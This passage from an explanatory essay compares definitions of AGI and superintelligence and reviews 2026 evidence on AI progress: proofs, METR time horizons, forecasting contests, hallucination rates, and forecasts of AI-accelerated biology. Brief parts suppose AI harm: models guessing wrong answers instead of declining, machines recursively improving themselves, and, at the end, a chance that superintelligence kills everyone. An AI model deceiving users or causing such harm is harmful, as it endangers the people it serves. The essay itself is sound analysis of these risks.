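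Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 machine, which he calls a "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in a finite time under certain conditions. These include that every ability below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, and that the machine's lead over experts keeps growing until it is large enough. The conclusion nearly restates these conditions. The theorem assumes that improvement continues rather than fades, which is the point Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about.

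### One uneven machine under several definitions

A hypothetical machine beats everyone alive in eight of ten equally important domains. In the other two, long-term memory and visual reasoning, it is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults. If beating everyone counts as 100, its average percentile is 88.

| Rule | AGI, if the standard is the median | Superintelligence, if the standard is beating everyone |
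|---|---|---|
| Most domains | Yes: 8 of 10 | Yes: 8 of 10 |
| Virtually all domains | No: 8 of 10 is too few | No: 8 of 10 is too few |
| Average across domains | Yes: 88 is above 50 | No: 88 is below 100 |
| Lowest domain | No: 40 is below 50 | No: 40 is below 100 |

The machine is a superintelligence if judged by most domains, an ordinary AGI if judged by its average, and neither if judged by its weakest domain. The average also depends on the scale. Percentiles stop at 100, however far ahead the machine is. Suppose instead that the best human scores 1 in each domain, and the machine scores 10 in its strong domains and 0.4 in its weak ones. Its average is then 8.08, about eight times the best human's, even though many people still have a better memory than the machine.

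"Levels of AGI" does not specify the share of domains in which a machine must reach a level, and this omission has an even larger effect. If the share is 80%, this machine is at level 5, a superintelligence. If it is 90%, one of its weak domains has to be included, and the machine falls to level 1, Emerging, alongside the ChatGPT of 2023.

Under OpenAI's definition, whether the machine is an AGI depends on which abilities jobs require. Suppose every job needs three of the ten domains, all combinations are equally common, and the machine outperforms people only at jobs that need neither weak domain. It then outperforms them at 47% of jobs and falls just short of being an AGI. If each job needs only two domains, the machine outperforms people at 62% of jobs and qualifies.

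The machine does not meet most of the other definitions. It scores below 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure unless it earns full marks in its two weak domains, and Aguirre would not count it as a full AGI. Burnell and colleagues would report its whole profile and note its significant weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues require median performance on most tasks for AGI, so the machine can qualify, but two weak domains out of ten are too many for their definition of superintelligence. It would not make people obsolete either, because they could still help with its memory and vision.

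A strict rule makes the most sense for deciding whether a machine can replace a person entirely, since one missing ability can ruin a whole job. It is a poor guide to danger, because a machine with a bad memory could still design a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before the AGI score, notes that an AI could threaten national security without counting as an AGI, because it can't fold clothes. It therefore recommends watching particular abilities, such as cyberattacks, expert virology and automated AI research.

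The same work argues that there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, because different abilities arrive at different times, but it still considers "superintelligence" a useful term for systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. That objection also applies to superintelligence, since a machine can become vastly better than people at different tasks in different decades.

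### Could AGI and superintelligence arrive close together?

If AGI requires at least median ability in every domain, the imaginary machine becomes an AGI when its ability in its two weak domains rises from the 40th percentile to the 50th. By then it already beats everyone in every other domain, so it only has to improve further in those two to beat everyone at everything.

They could still take a long time. If human ability follows a bell curve, the 40th percentile is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the median, while the best person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above it. At a steady pace, going from the median to that level takes about 19 times as long as going from the 40th percentile to the median. If the first stage takes a year, the second takes 19 years, and if the first takes three weeks, the second takes about 13 months. The eight strong domains do not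 shorten the wait by themselves, because the machine has the same distance to cover in the weak ones.

They could shorten it indirectly. If the machine is already better than everyone at programming and AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses, as Hendrycks and colleagues' recursive AI would. Developers could also concentrate on the two domains that still need work. Some weaknesses may disappear all at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that computers can already memorise large parts of the internet and copy everything they have learned without loss. A machine that learned to store its experiences might therefore go from poor to superhuman memory without spending much time near the human median.

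The interval also depends on the standard for superintelligence. A machine that beat every individual in all ten domains would meet Morris and colleagues' standard, but to meet Genewein and colleagues' it would still have to outperform an entire research field. Under looser definitions, the imaginary machine can count as superintelligent before it counts as general AI, because it beats everyone in "most" domains before it reaches the median in all of them.

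The same reversal would last longer if one weakness were slow to fix. Suppose the last ability machines lacked took decades to develop because it required years of practice in the physical world. During those decades, a machine could do better science than any living person and still not be an AGI by the strictest definitions.

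## From 1997: where machines have passed people, and where they have not

For decades, machines overtook people in one domain at a time. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by 3½ to 2½. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter had already changed his mind after Kasparov lost a single game to the machine in 1996, saying he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not.

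Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's method to work well. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, learned which moves looked promising from human games and from playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Many players had thought that playing Go well required a kind of intuition that computers lacked. AlphaFold, whose second version appeared in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which nobody can do just by looking at the sequence. It was therefore compared with other programs rather than with people, and its predictions were checked against laboratory experiments.

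Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable because Deep Blue showed that winning at chess required less than he had supposed, although people sometimes complain that sceptics change their standards after each of these results. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field has changed its view of what kind of thing intelligence is. It argues that as systems learn more, people contribute in other ways, often ones that tests do not record. In the most famous AI result of 2026, people contributed by choosing where to look.

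### Mathematics, and whom the machines have beaten

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in 1859. Primes become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a much tighter limit on how far that estimate can differ from the true count (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

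The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have a mathematical guarantee that they cannot accept a false proof.

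The checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish. That length is enough to explain why the argument is hard to understand, so it need not be a counterexample to Deutsch's claim that no theory is beyond human understanding. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so much of its material came from human mathematicians.

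It is less clear which people the machine has surpassed, because Claude did not work alone. Alpöge spent months guiding it, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the result shows that an expert with an AI can outperform all the experts who came before. It does not show how far either Claude or Alpöge would have got alone.

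Other results needed less guidance. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release in October of 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. If you spin a globe, its axis stays in place, and mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always happens in certain spaces with infinitely many dimensions. In technical terms, they asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

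The paper proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. This is much closer to a machine outperforming a whole field by itself.

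Neither result meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts reliably and at virtually everything. Announcements of solved problems leave out failed attempts, so we cannot judge from them how reliable the models are. People can also still improve on what machines produce. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September.

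### Time horizons

Famous proofs are exceptional cases. METR tries to measure ordinary technical work, and it does so by asking how long a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, which they call the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
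2. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each.
3. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. In 2025 METR put the long-run doubling time at seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth in a year.

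A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 27 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because agents often write a program in one go where a person would keep revising. That is far less than the 10,000-fold speedup in Bostrom's example of an emulated brain.

Tasks that take an expert equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so it does not have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

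The horizon also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people. A model that fails at half of all 27-hour tasks could be better or worse than a good engineer, depending on how often engineers fail at them. Kinniment and colleagues compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and found that the models usually matched or beat them. This is good evidence that machines have caught up with individual professionals in these areas, but no evidence that they have a lead like Stockfish's or are better than a large team.

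#### How exact the figures are

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doublings in the length of task AI can complete may therefore hide large differences in how much the models improved.

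The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

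Forecasts have been hard to judge for the same reason. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, METR estimated that one model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that her guess had been much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

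People can also become harder for a machine to beat when they use better models themselves. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. A machine that beat an engineer using Opus 4.6 might therefore only tie with the same engineer using Fable 5.

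### Forecasting

A computer can check a proof or a program at once, but nobody can check a forecast until the event happens. Forecasting also requires broad knowledge of politics, business and science. It is therefore a useful test of whether machines can do more than solve well-defined puzzles.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that the forecasting site Metaculus runs for people and machines. It was the first time an AI had won, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that on questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but a year before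 that it had been 20 points.

The two contests compare machines with different opponents. Winning the Cup means finishing ahead of every individual who entered, which usually takes some luck as well as skill when there are many entrants. Machines have caught up with, but not passed, a team that combines ten professionals' forecasts. Such a team is harder to beat because its members' separate errors partly cancel out.

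Machines may never forecast much better than a group of ten professionals, and that would not necessarily count against them. Some events may be so close to random that ten professionals already predict them about as well as anyone could, and Yudkowsky's definition allows a tie where nobody could do better. But nobody knows how much better a perfect forecaster would do, so a tie could mean either that machines have reached the limit of what can be predicted or only that they have matched good professionals.

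### Where models still do badly

If superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, a machine's weakest results matter as much as its strongest. One weakness is that many models answer factual questions when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the figures for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and those for the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

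| Model | Company | Month of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or declined, not of all its answers. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At a rate of 59%, it gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and declines 164. At 4%, it gets 16 wrong and declines 384. It gets the same number right in both cases, but only the second version is much use to someone who cannot check the answers.

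The difference between 59% and 4% suggests that guessing is an avoidable flaw in this kind of AI. Developers can probably reduce it, though doing so may make the models worse in other ways. The figures do not include a human score, so they do not show that models are worse than people, who often bluff too.

Judging research is a clearer weakness, because there is a human score to compare with. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and one below it.

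With only 92 pairs, a model that chose at random would often score between 45% and 55%, and would occasionally reach 60%. The test therefore cannot show that the newer models are worse judges than the older ones, or even that the best model was much better than chance. But the gap between 60% and 77% is about 16 pairs, which is too large to attribute to luck in a single test. Despite its abilities elsewhere, GPT-6.2 Astra shows no sign here of being able to tell a good research proposal from a poor one.

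METR found something similar, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs. The best recent models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", but staff considered none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

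### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

These results suggest that machines are strongest where a computer can mark the answer. This is because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This works well when a computer can score millions of attempts at a proof or a program, but much less well when the score depends on an expert's opinion or on whether a research direction has succeeded three years later.

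*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, looked for a recent speed-up on several measures and found one on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. METR's results point the same way. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test, which a program can pass even if it is too badly written to use.

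Reports from inside AI companies also show a large gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarises figures OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which implies a 50% horizon of a few hours on the company's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Naam found that the lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

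Part of this gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, while an employee already knows the code. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and an employee 30 minutes, it is four times longer on METR's scale. Correcting for a difference of that size would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about eight. The remaining gap would still be large, and Naam reports that the gap has been widening.

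However, OpenAI's figures do not fully fit the division between checkable and open-ended work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for the software that runs the company's models, even though programming is supposed to be what they do best. This suggests that size, complexity and unfamiliar code can cause a model to fail even when a computer could check the result.

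There is also evidence that ability does carry over. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found that horizons were growing exponentially there too, although their lengths varied greatly. If that growth continues, the weak areas will eventually reach the level the strong ones are at now. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests of AI, while it rates the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". The forecasting bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, on questions that no computer could mark at the time.

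Working on hard proofs may also train some of the same skills as open-ended research. Someone looking for a proof has to decide which of many approaches to spend another week on, and Claude's late suggestion to Alpöge was presumably a choice of this kind. But the author of a bad research proposal may never find out that it was bad, whereas a mathematician who chooses a bad approach finds out when the proof fails. A model training on proofs can get this feedback thousands of times.

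Machines with poor judgement could still make fast progress if they can test ideas quickly and with few resources. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, and only one in fifty of a machine's. The machine needs ten times as many attempts, which hardly matters if each test takes an hour on a spare computer but matters a great deal if each is a two-year experiment. For now, companies combine machine work with human judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that can take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, even though people still make such choices there.

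Tests like TASTE would not detect it if machines became better than people at open-ended judgement, because they score a model by how often it agrees with experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong, and a perfect score would show only that it had learned their opinions. To find out who judges better, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, which could take years and would cost far more than asking a panel.

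## From 2005: curing disease, faster science and abundance

Good predicted in 1962 that intelligent machines would bring giant strides in medicine every month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later set a timetable for such advances. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. Nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, would help reverse ageing. Machines would do the necessary research. Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the increase in speed alone would account for the century of progress. The estimate also assumes that experiments would run a million times faster.

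Some of Kurzweil's dates have passed. In 2003 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected such drugs in five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene. The GLP-1 drugs that now treat obesity work mainly by reducing hunger. An article quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Kurzweil, Radical Life Extension at the Futurist* said society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. In Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), Kurzweil called radical life extension "only a couple of decades away". Two decades later, world life expectancy at birth is about 73.

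Kurzweil is still optimistic and now expects a standard of living considered luxurious today to be fairly cheap in the 2030s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. The heads of AI companies make similar promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could in theory then have anything else. Neither he nor Hassabis explained in these statements how this would happen.

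### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, has made the most detailed case, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person could do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and can work alone for weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

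The AI Amodei describes is close to a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking in a year, and so would match the standard's 200,000 years of expert work in about a week. The main difference is that Amodei requires superiority in "most relevant fields" rather than virtually all tasks.

Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Models have since met part of his description by proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, but they judge research proposals poorly, which suggests that they do not yet meet all of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027, but says it could take much longer.

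Amodei predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, powerful AI would produce the progress in biology that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He expects this to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. His argument has four steps:

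1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
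3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often.

Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. Bacteria have thousands of features that someone might have studied for 25 years without finding anything useful. Researchers who make several discoveries may have better laboratories and more funding than their rivals, as well as more talent.

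Even if major discoveries came ten times as often, biology might not progress ten times as fast. If those discoveries contribute half of all progress and the other half continues at its present rate, biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. But if discovery takes half the time needed for each advance, and testing and development take the rest, making only discovery ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.8, and ten years would bring 18 years of progress. Amodei's forecast depends on something closer to the first case, and he says that most other progress in biology follows from the major discoveries.

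He would be surprised by 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because some experiments take years whatever happens, so the first year might produce little. After that, a very large number of projects could finish at about the same time.

#### Cancer and lifespan

Amodei supports his forecasts with past trends, some of which fit better than others. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take 148 years. Rates would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a century, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the existing trend into a shorter period.

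Doubling the human lifespan to 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Life expectancy can rise from about 40 to 75, as it did during the 20th century, without any such change. If half of a population dies at 5 and the other half at 75, average life expectancy is 40. Preventing all the childhood deaths raises it to 75, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Amodei acknowledges this difference, and also points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. These are better reasons than the 20th-century rise to think ageing can be slowed, though neither shows how to do it in people.

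### What more intelligence cannot speed up

An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence and asks what else would hold up progress if there were plenty of it. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Often one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.
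- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. A superintelligence might do no better until someone built a larger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow quickly. If an error becomes ten times larger every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only three days.
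- **Human rules and habits.** Laws require clinical trials, governments act slowly, and people may refuse a treatment. Amodei thinks some of these constraints protect people and others merely waste time.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computing uses energy.

Amodei expects AI to gradually work around every limit except physical law, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI could get round each limit.

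### If drug discovery took no time

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients. The table uses round, illustrative figures for one that takes 13.

| Stage | Today | With instant discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and designing a molecule | 4 years | 0 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
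| Phase 2: first tests of whether it works | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3: large trials | 3 years | 3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 1 year |
| **Total** | **13 years** | **9 years** |

An AI that designed the molecule in a second would save four years, or 31% of the time. Choosing the right molecule could save more, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Suppose a company tests three candidates one after another. The first two fail at the end of phase 2, after five years each, and the third succeeds, so the whole effort takes 23 years. Instant discovery would reduce this to 19 years, picking the successful molecule first would reduce it to 13, and doing both would reduce it to nine.

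Amodei thinks trials themselves could become much shorter, taking about a year per drug from start to finish. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to show that a drug raises survival from 50% to 55%, but only about 20 if the drug raises it to 90%. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, as a precedent.

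Smaller trials do not remove every delay. A trial with 20 patients would almost certainly miss a side effect that harms one person in a thousand. Researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. A trial of a treatment to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to run for years before enough untreated people became ill.

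Ageing is the hardest case, since nobody can show within a year that a drug makes people live to 150. Amodei therefore thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker, a measurable sign of how much a body has aged. It would have to stay accurate even when researchers designed drugs to improve it. Grey hair would fail this test, because dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer.

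### What AI is doing for scientists now

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that a general-purpose model can do part of the discovery stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that use reasoning and code to design proteins. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five human proteins. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. At least one design bound to each target.

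The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. It also compares the result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program. The comparison is rough because some targets can be much harder than others. On a computer-scored test, 43.7% of designs from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. That suggests general models may soon outperform RFdiffusion, although nobody has yet confirmed the newer model's designs in a laboratory.

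A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. It may not reach the right part of the body, or it may bind without affecting the disease. In the drug example, the OpenAI models would help with the first four years and leave the other nine almost unchanged.

Surveys of scientists show a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. A researcher with a 45-hour week could then do the same work in about 38 hours. Spending all the saved time on research would raise output by about 18%, far less than the tenfold increase Amodei expects from powerful AI.

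Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). If a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month, can test all ten, and one in ten is right, it makes one discovery a month. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 20, two will be right, but the laboratory can still test only ten. If it picks those ten at random, it still makes one discovery a month on average, and the backlog grows by ten each month. If AI can rank the hypotheses so that the best ten include 80% of the right ones, the laboratory makes 1.6 discoveries a month. In this example, better judgement matters more than a larger supply of ideas, but current models are bad at judging research.

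Hall also notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping scientists as much in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. It found that scientists use AI most where the model already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

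Scientists nevertheless expect much more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of those they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). So far, though, reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science.

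### Limits on any superintelligence

Better models may remove some of these bottlenecks, but others would remain however intelligent a machine became. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Physics | Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing it takes energy |
| Real time | An experiment that no computer can simulate accurately takes as long as it takes |
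| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and materials |
| Ignorance | Nobody can measure everything exactly, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems may take any computer an impractical amount of time, at least in the worst cases |
| Logic | No program can answer every well-defined question |

Most of these overlap with Amodei's five. He adds human rules, and Genewein and colleagues add mathematical limits. Worst-case limits often matter less than they seem to, because a problem that is practically impossible to solve perfectly in every case may still have good approximate solutions in most of the cases people care about.

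Genewein and colleagues say that it is hard to predict from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The long lives of turtles show that physics allows an animal to survive for two centuries. The table can't be used to determine whether doctors could keep a human body alive that long, because that depends on human cells. It does rule out a quick proof of success, because a study of whether people reach 150 has to run in real time unless researchers can simulate the body accurately or find a reliable biomarker.

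### Growth and abundance

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because growth depends more on people and politics. He describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. At 20% growth it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is roughly China's level today. At 10%, the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century, reaching $12,400 would take about 19 years.

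AI could make thinking cheap even if it stopped getting smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They compare the result to the Industrial Revolution and call it "Cognitive Industrialization". It would not require superintelligence, but today's trends would have to continue.

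Even if AI did all the thinking for free, some things would still be expensive. Suppose design, planning and management account for 30% of the price of a house, and land, materials and physical labour make up the rest. The house would still cost 70% as much as before. Robots could reduce the cost of labour and materials, but they could not create more land in the middle of a city.

### How long should people wait?

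About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence would cure ageing, any delay means deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, because the future could contain an enormous number of people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive and reaches a very different conclusion. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

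His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

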